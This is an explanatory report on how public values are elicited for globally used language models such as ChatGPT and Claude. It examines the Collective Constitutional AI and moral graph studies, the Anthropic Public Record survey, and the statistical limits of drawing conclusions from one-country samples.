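# Eliciting values for globally used language models: the limits of one-country studies

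## What is value elicitation, and why does its geography matter?

Value elicitation is the practice of asking people how an AI model should behave, by survey, vote, ranking, interview or group deliberation, so that developers can use the answers when they build or correct the model. This report covers large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write replies to whatever a person types. The best known are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic. Their developers face many questions that better engineering cannot answer, such as whether the model should take sides in politics, or what it should tell a person with chest pain. As OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" where ethics and values are at stake. Value elicitation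 gives people outside the company a part in making those choices.

In several of the best-known projects, researchers recruited all their participants in one country, but the models have users in nearly every country. Even if the survey was well run, the answers may not hold for users elsewhere.

### From a judgement to a model's behaviour

Suppose researchers ask a thousand adults in one country whether they agree that "the AI should not give medical advice", and 70 percent do. That judgement can reach a model in two ways.

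One way to bring elicited values into a model is through a document. Researchers collect statements, participants vote on them, and someone picks the statements with enough support and rewrites each as an instruction. The instructions go into a constitution, a written set of principles that a developer uses to train a model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the developer prompts a model to check its own draft answers against a principle and rewrite them, then trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model also compares pairs of answers using the principles, and the developer uses those comparisons in a further round of training. Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment with about a thousand Americans, applied this procedure to publicly chosen principles. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour. The company writes it mainly for human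 readers and uses several techniques to train its models toward it.

Whoever rewrites the vote as an instruction has to settle two questions that the 70 percent did not vote on. The first is what counts as medical advice, such as whether it includes the usual dose of a common painkiller or an explanation of a blood test. The second is how firmly the instruction binds. OpenAI gives every policy in the Spec a level of authority. A fairly small set of hard rules cannot be lifted by users or by the businesses that build products on the model, and most of these rules forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, cause physical harm or break the law. A larger set consists of defaults, which the model follows when neither the user nor the business has asked for something else. Some defaults, such as tone, shift with hints in the conversation, while others, such as objectivity, give way only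 to an explicit instruction. A hospital could switch off "no medical advice" for its staff if it were a default, but as a hard rule it would apply to a nurse in a remote clinic as strictly as to a frightened teenager.

Public opinion is also only one of several inputs. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, staff from across the company approve the final text, and outside views come in through feedback forms, published criticism and what OpenAI calls democratic inputs. Even once the sentence is in the Spec, the model may not follow it. OpenAI says that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and that training can never cover every situation users bring. OpenAI released a set of test scenarios to measure how far its models depart from the Spec.

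The other way in needs no written principle. A developer shows a person a question, say from someone who has had a headache for four days and wants to know what to take, together with two or more candidate answers. One names a drug and a dose; another advises seeing a doctor. The person picks the better one. Many thousands of such choices make up preference data, records of which of several model responses a person preferred. The developer then fits a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer $A$ a score $r(A)$ such that score differences reproduce the choices. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, is

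$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Finally, the developer trains the language model to give answers that earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If 70 percent of raters pick the referral to a doctor, the fitted score gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in its favour, and training pushes the model toward referrals.

The result depends on where the raters live. Suppose nine in ten live where 70 percent prefer the referral, and one in ten lives where only 20 percent do, because the nearest doctor is a day's journey away. Overall, 65 percent prefer the referral. The gap between the two answers' scores falls from 0.85 to about 0.62, and the model still recommends doctors to people who cannot easily reach one. A reward model can learn to score answers differently for different users if their questions contain a clue,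 such as the language or a mention of the place. Without one, it learns the same scores for everyone.

A critic can find a written principle, quote it and ask who voted for it, but the raters' preference for referrals is much harder to trace because it isn't written down anywhere in the trained model.

### Who answers, and for whom

Either way, the judgement may become a general rule, an instruction about behaviour that a model applies to all its users, wherever they live. Such a rule can be a default, which the model follows in both Lagos and Lyon unless a user asks for something different, and many users will never ask.

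A study's target population is the set of people for whom its result is meant to hold. Its sampling frame is the list or panel from which researchers can draw participants. For a study of how ChatGPT should treat medical questions, the target population might be all adults who use ChatGPT, while the sampling frame is a commercial panel of people in one country who have signed up to answer surveys for money. That study has national scope, meaning that all its participants live in one country. Researchers can make the participants more representative of that country, for instance by setting quotas for age, sex, region and education, but this doesn't add anyone from other countries.

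Studies are often less clear about what their participants are answering than about who they are. A study can ask people what they want for themselves, what they want for everyone, or what they believe their society expects, and one person's answers may differ. A pharmacist, for example, may want frank dosage advice for herself because she can check it, but favour a rule against medical advice for everyone because she has seen what patients do with instructions they half understand. She may also believe, mistakenly, that most people around her would disapprove of a machine acting as a doctor. Neither the bare statement "the AI should not give medical advice" nor a request to choose the "better" of two answers specifies which of these she is to judge.

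The distinction affects how a developer can use the results. People's wishes for themselves are good evidence for how the model should treat them and people like them, so they bear most directly on defaults and personal settings. Beliefs about what society expects are secondhand and sometimes mistaken accounts of local norms. Wishes for everyone are the easiest to over-interpret, because they look like the right basis for a general rule. An American who says that no one should get medical advice from an AI is expressing an opinion about Indonesians too, but a survey of Americans still doesn't sample Indonesian opinion.

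### Where the users are

OpenAI mostly reports its size as a number of users. It had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced on 31 July that its products had more than 1 billion active users, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By October its products reached over 1.2 billion people a week, according to one of the company's technology chiefs in Abrar's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026).

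OpenAI gives fewer user counts for single countries, and India is the best documented. The company put its weekly users there at more than 100 million in February 2026, roughly one in nine of its total at the time. OpenAI's undated report *Ending the capability overhang* places the United States and India at the top by total users. More recent statements put India ahead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview covered by NDTV Profit's *What Makes India ChatGPT's Biggest Market?* that more people use ChatGPT in India than in the United States. In November the head of OpenAI's Indian business also ranked India first by weekly users and said that its user base had doubled since January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). He gave no count. If the January figure was close to 100 million, India now has something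 like 200 million weekly users, a sixth of the 1.2 billion total, and the United States has fewer. At least five in six users would then live outside the United States. This estimate is rough because it relies on executives' remarks and a guess about the January figure.

Language gives a firmer indication. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) classifies adult users of ChatGPT's individual plans by the language of most of their messages. It finds that over half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, the most common being Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Since July 2023, the number of users has grown fastest in relative terms in Africa and Asia.

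OpenAI's newer country data instead measure how heavily each population uses ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks 144 countries by messages per person, and the October update, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), ranks countries the same way. A small country whose users write often can rank above a large one with many more users who write occasionally.

Anthropic's country shares also measure use, based on samples of conversations, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) reports that the United States accounted for 21.6 percent of Claude use in 2025, India for 7.2 percent, and Brazil, Japan and South Korea for 3.7 percent each. Anthropic measured India's share at 5.8 percent in about a million conversations from November 2025, and Madhyamam, a Malayalam newspaper, reported 7.12 percent for May 2026 in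 *India ranks second in AI usage*. Even on a measure that favours heavy users, more than three quarters of Claude use in 2025 took place outside the United States, the country with the largest share.

Anthropic also divides each country's share of use by its share of the working-age population, so a value of 1 means use in proportion to population. In its September 2025 report, the value was 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. India ranks second in the world by total use but, in a later edition of the report, 101st of 116 countries per working-age person, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026).

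As these low ratios suggest, a country's users are not a cross-section of its residents. The Indian Express reports that four areas (Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi) produce over half of India's Claude use. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT's users in India are younger than its users worldwide, and that people aged 18 to 24 send the largest share of messages in India. Even a perfect survey of Indian adults would therefore misrepresent Indian users, and a survey of American adults can have the same problem.

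People in different countries also use language models for different tasks. In May 2026, coursework made up 52 percent of Claude conversations in Tunisia, compared with 16 percent worldwide, according to THD's *La Tunisie se classe 48e sur 121 pays pour l’utilisation de Claude*. A rule about whether Claude may write a student's essay could therefore affect about half of the conversations there.

### What a good national sample leaves open

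A little algebra makes the problem exact. Let $w$ be the share of the target population that lives in the country where the study took place, $p_{in}$ the rate of agreement with a statement there, and $p_{out}$ the rate among everyone else. Agreement in the whole target population is

$$P = w\,p_{in} + (1 - w)\,p_{out}$$

and anyone who reports $p_{in}$ as though it were $P$ is off by

$$p_{in} - P = (1 - w)(p_{in} - p_{out})$$

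A national study estimates $p_{in}$. It contains no data on $p_{out}$.

If the 70 percent who oppose medical advice come from a survey of Americans, and countries are weighted by their 2025 share of Claude use, then $w = 0.216$. With a random sample of a thousand, the margin of error on the 70 percent is about plus or minus three points. But if nothing is known about users elsewhere, the share of all users who oppose medical advice could be anywhere from 15 percent (if nobody elsewhere does) to 94 percent (if everybody does). If 40 percent of users elsewhere oppose it, the total is 46 percent, which is no longer a majority. Surveying a hundred thousand Americans would cut the margin of error to a third of a point but would not narrow the range of 15 to 94 percent.

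Nobody believes the extremes of the range, but it separates what the survey measured from what a reader has to assume. The natural assumption is that people elsewhere answer much as Americans do, and that needs its own evidence. Altman doubts it on a related matter. In the interview covered by NDTV Profit, he called the United States "unusually negative on AI relative to the rest of the world", at least in what people say. This is an executive's impression, but if he is right, a sample of Americans could overstate how much restriction ChatGPT's users as a whole want.

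The value of $w$ also depends on what the developer chooses to count. Counting conversations gives the heaviest users the most weight, while counting users weights each person equally and, for ChatGPT, gives India more weight than the United States. A developer might also want to count people who do not use the model yet, or who are affected by other people's use, such as the relatives of a patient who followed its advice. Each choice defines a different target population, and a national sample fits some of them well. If a company wants to set a default for its users in one country, a careful survey of those users is the right method. Abrar reports that OpenAI is exploring a distinct version of its products for India, and for such a version the relevant opinions would be those of Indian users.

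## What have studies within one country done?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that works on public input into AI, asked about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They turned the most widely supported answers into a constitution and trained a model on it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) say they believe this was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. They are also unusually frank about the many judgement calls they made.

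### From a thousand Americans to 75 principles

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not match on race because they were limited to the categories PureSpectrum tracked. They also included only people who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had produced confused and off-topic submissions. Huang and colleagues assume that the filter did not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. This defence is weak, because hearing of ChatGPT is a far lower bar than both reading about generative AI and discussing it. The sample represents Americans who were already following AI in 2023 and leaves out people who became interested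 later.

Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people read one another's short statements and mark each with agree, disagree or pass, without arguing with one another. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. People could add their own statements only after voting on 30, or on all of them if there were fewer. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. According to Anthropic's 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, which shares the paper's title, the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution cannot fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

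Polis then sorts voters into opinion groups. It starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Here at most 14 percent of the cells held a vote, since 1,002 people cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing many columns into a few, to place every participant on a two-dimensional map, and a clustering algorithm called k-means to group nearby points. In this case it found two groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) questions this procedure on the grounds that principal component analysis is not designed for binary votes and that the clustering step, though standard, may not suit a deliberation.

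The grouping matters because the score that decided which statements survived depends on it. Group-aware consensus, or GAC, is the product of the estimated agreement rates in all the groups. For a statement $s$ and a set of groups $G$,

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose one group has 900 members, of whom 95 percent agree with a statement, and the other has 100 members, of whom half agree. Overall support is 90.5 percent, but the score is only $0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$. The formula leaves out group size to protect small groups from the majority, so disagreement among 100 people can greatly lower the score of a statement that most of the other 900 like. Since no factor can exceed 1, adding another group, such as one from another country, can never raise a score.

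The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The effective cut-off was 0.723, which with two groups means about 85 percent agreement in each, or unanimity in one and 72 percent in the other. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took public statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 ideas too, because they thought training was more likely to succeed with a constitution of similar length. The cut-off therefore depended on the length of the document Anthropic's staff had written, not on a judgement about how much agreement a rule needs, and a longer document would have let in more of the public's statements.

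Two opposing statements fell short because the groups disagreed about them: that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Americans therefore disagreed among themselves on a question that readers might expect to divide countries.

Next the team reworded the statements as training instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging near-duplicates kept popular ideas from counting several times but discarded evidence of how many people had thought of them, and Anthropic says it is unsure whether it struck the right balance. Nobody voted on which principle should take priority when two conflict, and Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model.

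The resulting text has 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints alongside the company's own 58. About half the concepts overlap. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and they more often describe good behaviour than forbid bad behaviour. They don't mention medical advice, which one of Anthropic's principles discourages the model from giving. The seed statements shown to participants included a rule against posing as a medical or legal professional, and the broader statement "AI should not give advice" won too little support to be included.

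### What the public's principles changed

To find out whether any of this affected behaviour, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The "public" model learned from the 75 principles and the "standard" model from Anthropic's 58. The researchers tested both on general knowledge and language understanding (MMLU) and on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). To compare helpfulness and harmlessness, human raters chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with Anthropic's commercial model Claude Instant 1.2 fixed at zero.

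| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, percent correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K, percent correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The only gap of any size is in harmlessness, where the standard model leads by 22 Elo points. Anthropic's blog post reported no significant difference, while Huang and colleagues call the gap only just significant. Under the usual Elo formula, the standard model would win about 53 percent of comparisons, an advantage few users would notice.

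The clearest change was in social bias. The public model had lower bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out the facts needed to answer it. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small, though the drop was especially large for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the accessibility principles may explain the disability result. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model without those principles.

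OpinionQA compares a model's answers to opinion-poll questions with those of American political groups. On this test, the public model resembled every group less than the standard model did, by two to three percentage points, even though its principles came from a representative sample of Americans. This is probably because it declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the principles on impartiality. A model can therefore follow what people want from an AI and become less like those people. A developer who judged the elicitation only by comparing the model's opinions with the public's would have considered it a slight failure.

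The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these examples don't show how common the differences are. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was not, while the standard model declined to take a view. The standard model wrote a very scary story about death when asked for one, but the public model refused. One of the public's principles reads "Choose the response that is least scary", though the people who agreed that an AI should not be scary were probably not thinking of ghost stories. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution, and they list this among the main gaps in their work.

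Like the people who wrote the principles, the raters were in the United States. Huang and colleagues recruited them through Surge AI, a company that supplies people to label data, and collected 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The raters judged the resulting model to be about as helpful as before.

Huang and colleagues describe their sample as small and not globally representative, and they think the constitution is unlikely to reflect other publics. They are even wary of presenting it as the will of the American public as a whole. They argue that anyone using the method must define the relevant public explicitly "to avoid implicitly assuming universality".

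### Interviews and group discussions

A vote on a short sentence reveals little about what the voter understood by it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, make this objection to Collective Constitutional AI. They overstate it in places. They list "The AI should not give advice" as one of the values the process found, though that statement failed for lack of support. But they also cite "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which did become a principle and gives a model almost no guidance.

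Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, replaces the vote with an interview. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. When you pick a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, looking for a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects a value, while checking that it is open is only a means to an end. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 asked each participant how an AI should respond to one of three people: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old will not do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. If the participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit.

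Then GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from acting on one value to acting on another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value's card to the second's and labelled it with the context in which the judgment applied. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph. The researchers found the leading values in each context with PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. It passes support along the arrows, so if people judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, some of A's support passes to D.

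Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through the research platform Prolific to match the country on age, sex and political affiliation. The participants, who took a median of 15 minutes, produced a graph of 85 values connected by 100 arrows. When shown where their own value had ended up, 89 percent thought its position was fair. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one. The value that came up most often in those 60 conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top as more votes came in when values were ranked by PageRank, but slipped slightly when they were ranked by a plain count of votes. This is a single case, but it illustrates the method's aim of giving people with relevant experience more influence without anyone naming experts in advance.

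Klingefjord and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write stories that made each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, then asked people whether it was one. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect how well GPT-4 writes, and the researchers concede that its biases could affect the results. They also had not trained a model on the graph, so the study has no equivalent of the comparison between the public and standard models.

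The study's questions also reflect its focus on one country. The homework problem would make sense to parents in most countries, but the January 6 riot is part of American politics, and abortion may divide people differently elsewhere. Asking Nigerians the same three questions would therefore not produce a Nigerian equivalent of the study. Klingefjord and colleagues say they chose Americans because of cost, and that it remains to be seen how well the process works in very different cultures such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

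Both projects looked for agreement across a cross-section of the country. A community that makes up a few percent of the population contributes only a few dozen people to a sample of a thousand, and Polis will not pick it out unless its members also vote alike. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) started from such communities instead. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, held deliberative discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about what each wanted from AI systems and what worried them. The groups discussed actual outputs of language models, which reduces the risk that people endorse a phrase like "not scary" without picturing what it would mean in practice. Such discussions cannot show how common a view is in any population. They are better suited to bringing out concerns and the reasons behind them, and Bergman and colleagues argue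 that they can draw out norms that participants had not previously put into words.

### A survey fifty times larger

Anthropic's most recent study of the American public, *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (2026), reports answers from 51,993 people aged 16 and over. The polling company YouGov surveyed them through its online panel in November and December 2025. The study has 52 parallel samples, one each for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, with a target of about 1,000 people in most of them. YouGov set quotas within each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, and the published figures use weights that match the sample to the census.

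This design gives up some national precision to provide more detail about states. Residents of small states had a much better chance of taking part than Californians, so the weights have to reduce small states' influence on the national results. The stated national margin of error, 0.6 percentage points, is about what a simple random sample of 27,000 would give. The margin for individual states ranges from 2.6 to 9.1 points.

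The Public Record is a survey of attitudes to AI and does not produce rules for a model. Respondents ranked their hopes, rated their fears and said who should regulate AI. Seventy-one percent wanted the government involved, 64 percent worried about job losses, and 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used. A developer could not work out from these answers how Claude should reply to a person with chest pain. The Collective Intelligence Project had already run a smaller, similar exercise. Its *Alignment Assemblies* lists a 2023 pilot with OpenAI on which risks of language models the American public wanted measured and reduced.

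The Public Record adds the views of people whom other value elicitation methods miss. It deliberately includes people who never use AI, whereas Collective Constitutional AI screened out anyone who was not following AI. People who do not use AI answer differently, with 70 percent fearing job losses, compared with 54 percent of those who use it daily at work. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly and expand it outside the United States, but gives no date or list of countries.

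### Why researchers stay in one country

One reason researchers sample a single country is that they can buy a ready-made panel from companies such as PureSpectrum, Prolific and YouGov. In the United States, they can order a sample that matches the population on several traits at once and check it against census figures. Staying within one country is also cheaper, since each additional country needs its own recruitment and quotas.

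Language is a particular obstacle for Polis because participants vote on sentences that other participants wrote. With a second language, someone would have to translate each new statement before speakers of the other language could read it. Merging duplicates would also become harder. Even in English, three people had to work independently and then negotiate to decide which statements meant the same thing. With translated statements, they would also have to decide whether two sentences differed in meaning or only in translation. For communities with little experience of generative AI, Huang and colleagues recommend more explanation beforehand, more time for deliberation, and language and presentation that suit local norms, all of which take money and local knowledge.

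A national public is also easy to identify. Anthropic considered recruiting through social media advertisements, opinion articles, its own contacts or networks of AI researchers from minority groups, and settled on a representative US sample as "a reasonable and manageable first step". Outsiders can check whether such a sample matches the population, for example by looking up how many American adults are over 65. They cannot do this for users of Claude, whose make-up only Anthropic knows, or for people affected by AI, of whom no list exists. Researchers also tend to study the place they know. Huang and colleagues say they focused on the United States partly because several of them are based there. This makes sense when moderators must judge whether a stranger's sentence is a joke, an insult or a serious proposal.

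Starting within one country was arguably the right choice. In 2023 nobody knew whether a public vote could be turned into training material, and the early attempts went badly. Pilot participants submitted gibberish, and the first trained models answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful previous responses. Anthropic also concluded that it had probably made a mistake in training both models on the same set of prompts, since some of the public's principles had no bearing on those prompts. A team working in ten languages at once would have struggled to tell such faults from cultural differences. The main technical finding, that changing the constitution changes the model but leaves its abilities intact, also does not depend on the voters' nationality.

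In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project hoped that communities around the world would follow the experiment's example and train models that fit their own culture and circumstances. It later helped groups write their own constitutions, and its *Community Models* reports that they did so with enthusiasm but made limited use of the results. Other researchers have since recruited participants across many countries at once.

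Defenders of starting with one country can also say that the realistic alternative in 2023 was a constitution written by a handful of Anthropic employees. A thousand Americans are a broader group, but the public constitution they produced leaves out a concern that Anthropic's own includes. Four principles in Anthropic's constitution ask for the response least likely to offend people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. The public constitution has no such principle, although one of the seed statements asked the AI to be "respectful of non-Western perspectives". Its closest principle is about accepting people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds.

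## When do findings from one country hold in another?

A survey can be wrong about a model's users for two reasons. Sampling error arises because researchers question only some of the people they could have reached, and these people differ by chance from the rest. Coverage error arises because part of the target population had no chance of taking part. A larger sample reduces only sampling error.

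### What a larger sample cannot fix

Suppose 70 percent of users in country A support some default, 50 percent of users elsewhere support it, and A has 20 percent of all users. Support among all users is then 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54 percent. A's figure is too high by $(1 - w)(p_{in} - p_{out}) = 0.8 \times (70 - 50) = 16$ points, where $w$ is again A's share of users. With 1,000 respondents in A, the margin of error is about 2.8 points. With 52,000, roughly the size of Anthropic's Public Record, it falls to 0.4 points, but A's figure is still 16 points too high.

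A random sample of ten users from the whole world would have about the same typical error as the 52,000 from A. Ten people are too few for a survey, but the comparison shows how little the extra respondents in A improve a worldwide estimate. Researchers with money for 1,000 interviews would do much better to hold 500 in A and 500 elsewhere, and weight the results 20 and 80 percent. If both halves were random samples of users, the margin of error would be about 3.6 points, with no coverage error.

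How much the 16 points matter depends on the claim. "Most users support this default" is still true at 54 percent and would become false only if support elsewhere fell below 45 percent, whereas "At least 60 percent support it" is false at 54 percent. Researchers who cannot afford to survey other countries can still calculate and report how different the rest of the world would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

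### Reweighting, and what it leaves behind

Perhaps users elsewhere answer differently because they are different kinds of people. Pollsters often correct for this by reweighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily until the sample has the same make-up as the population of interest. If $p_{in}(z)$ is the level of support in A among people of type $z$, and $q_{out}(z)$ is the share of users elsewhere who are of that type, the prediction for users elsewhere is

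$$\hat{p}_{out} = \sum_z p_{in}(z)\, q_{out}(z)$$

Suppose religious people make up 40 percent of users in A and 80 percent elsewhere. In A, 50 percent of religious users and 83.3 percent of other users support the default, which gives the overall 70 percent. If the same rates hold elsewhere, support there would be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 83.3 = 56.7 percent.

The true figure for users outside A is 50 percent. Reweighting has accounted for 13.3 of the 20 points between A and the rest, which is the part due to composition. The remaining 6.7 points come from living in a different country. Religious users elsewhere might support the default at 42 percent instead of the 50 percent in A, for example because their clergy have spoken against it. For all users together, the estimate is now 59.3 percent against a true 54, so the error has fallen from 16 points to about 5, but the researchers could not tell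 from A's data that this error remains.

Reweighting also makes the prediction less precise. Of 1,000 respondents in A, 400 are religious, and they now determine four fifths of the prediction, so its margin of error rises from 2.8 to 4.0 points. The margin is wider for rarer groups. If only 20 of the 1,000 live a day's journey from a doctor, the margin for that group alone is around 22 points, and if none do, reweighting can't account for the group at all. A survey of 500 users elsewhere would measure their support directly, to within about 4.4 points, and make most of this reweighting unnecessary.

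### The assumption behind the correction

Reweighting works when people of the same type answer alike in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when such an assumption is justified. Their subject is transportability, which they define for causal effects. Imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment $x$ on an outcome $y$ in each age group $z$. New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the result for New York (marked with a star) is

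$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

where $do(x)$ means that the experimenters set the treatment themselves instead of observing who chose it. The formula combines the Los Angeles trial with New York's age distribution, so nobody has to repeat the trial.

Some findings about language models are causal in this sense. For example, a developer might defend having a model recommend seeing a doctor by default by citing a trial in which the recommendation got more people to go. If the trial recorded how far each person lived from a clinic, the formula can adjust the result for a country with fewer clinics. The same reasoning applies to opinions, without the $do$, and Pearl and Bareinboim note that their method can also help carry statistical findings from one observational study to another.

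Choosing $z$ is difficult. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language proficiency, which is correlated with age but does not influence the outcome. Suppose the two cities have identical age distributions, but New Yorkers acquire their language skills younger. The cities then differ in proficiency, but the Los Angeles result still applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are instead older, the result may need adjusting. When nobody has measured age, researchers cannot tell from the data which case they are in.

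Value surveys have this problem whenever they ask a convenient question instead of measuring what matters. Suppose all devout people in A attend services. A second country is just as devout and has the same 70 percent support, but half of its devout people pray at home and never attend. Researchers who reweight A's results by attendance will think that only 20 percent of the second country is religious and will predict 76.7 percent support, when A's unadjusted figure would have been correct.

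Pearl and Bareinboim ask researchers to draw their assumptions in a selection diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects and square nodes mark every point at which the two populations might differ. In the invented example, a square pointing at religion is not a problem, because reweighting by religion corrects for that difference. Reweighting by religion fails if a square points directly at support for the default, because users of the same religion then answer differently depending on where they live. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of characteristics S-admissible, meaning sufficient for reweighting, if knowing which population someone belongs to doesn't help predict the outcome among people who share those characteristics and receive the same treatment. If squares point at every variable, researchers have to study the second population from scratch.

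Deciding where the squares belong takes knowledge of both countries, which researchers who stayed in one country often lack. But drawing the diagram does make them state their assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", since a stated assumption invites attack. Huang and colleagues declare a threat of this kind when they caution that their American sample is not globally representative. The caveat is true, but it doesn't help a developer decide which of the 75 public principles would also win support in Brazil. An assumption such as "Support for this principle depends on age and religion, and on nothing else that differs between the United States and Brazil" would be far more useful, partly because a Brazilian could explain why it is wrong.

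### The WEIRD argument

The best-known warning against assuming that people elsewhere are alike comes from psychology. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) objected that behavioural scientists made claims about all humans after studying people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They cite a count of leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007, in which 96 percent of research subjects came from Western industrialised countries with 12 percent of the world's population, and 68 percent came from the United States alone. After reviewing the existing comparative studies, they concluded that WEIRD people were often outliers, and so a poor basis for generalising about everyone else.

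One of their main examples is the Ultimatum Game. An experimenter gives two strangers a sum of money. The first proposes how to divide it, and the second accepts or rejects the offer. If the second rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. But among subjects in industrialised countries, most of them students, the first player typically offered 40 to 50 percent, and the second often rejected offers below about 30 percent. Some researchers attributed this to an evolved human sense of fairness and built evolutionary models to explain it.

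Then anthropologists and economists took the game to 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and nobody rejected them. In a related game where the second player cannot refuse, American adults gave away nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia. Almost half the societies contained people who rejected offers for being too generous, which students in the original experiments did not do. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the original experiments had measured a particular set of norms for dealing with money and strangers. Offers were higher in societies more involved in markets and in world religions, and these two factors accounted for much of the variation, which makes them obvious candidates for $z$. But reweighting an American sample to resemble the Tsimane would still fail, because almost no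 Americans live outside a market economy.

The review bears less directly on value elicitation than people who cite it tend to assume. Henrich and colleagues focus on things that psychologists had taken to be universal, and deliberately leave out personal values because researchers already expect those to differ between societies. Their review shows that confident guesses about what all humans share have often been wrong, even on matters that seemed more basic than opinions. It therefore does not show that Americans hold unusual opinions about chatbots.

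Henrich and colleagues also say that generalising from a narrow sample would be reasonable if good evidence already showed little variation across diverse populations, or if the sample sat near the middle of the human range. Little variation makes $p_{in} - p_{out}$ small wherever $p_{out}$ is measured, but a sample near the middle makes it small only on average. A study in a country near the middle could therefore give a fair estimate for all users together and still give a badly wrong one for Nigeria.

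### Findings that do travel

Some findings do generalise, although the WEIRD argument is often repeated as though none did. Henrich and colleagues themselves list several, including people's ability to recognise basic emotions in facial expressions and the habit of sorting plants and animals into a hierarchy of kinds. Children in every population studied eventually understand that another person can hold a false belief, though the age at which they pass a test of this ranges from four to at least nine.

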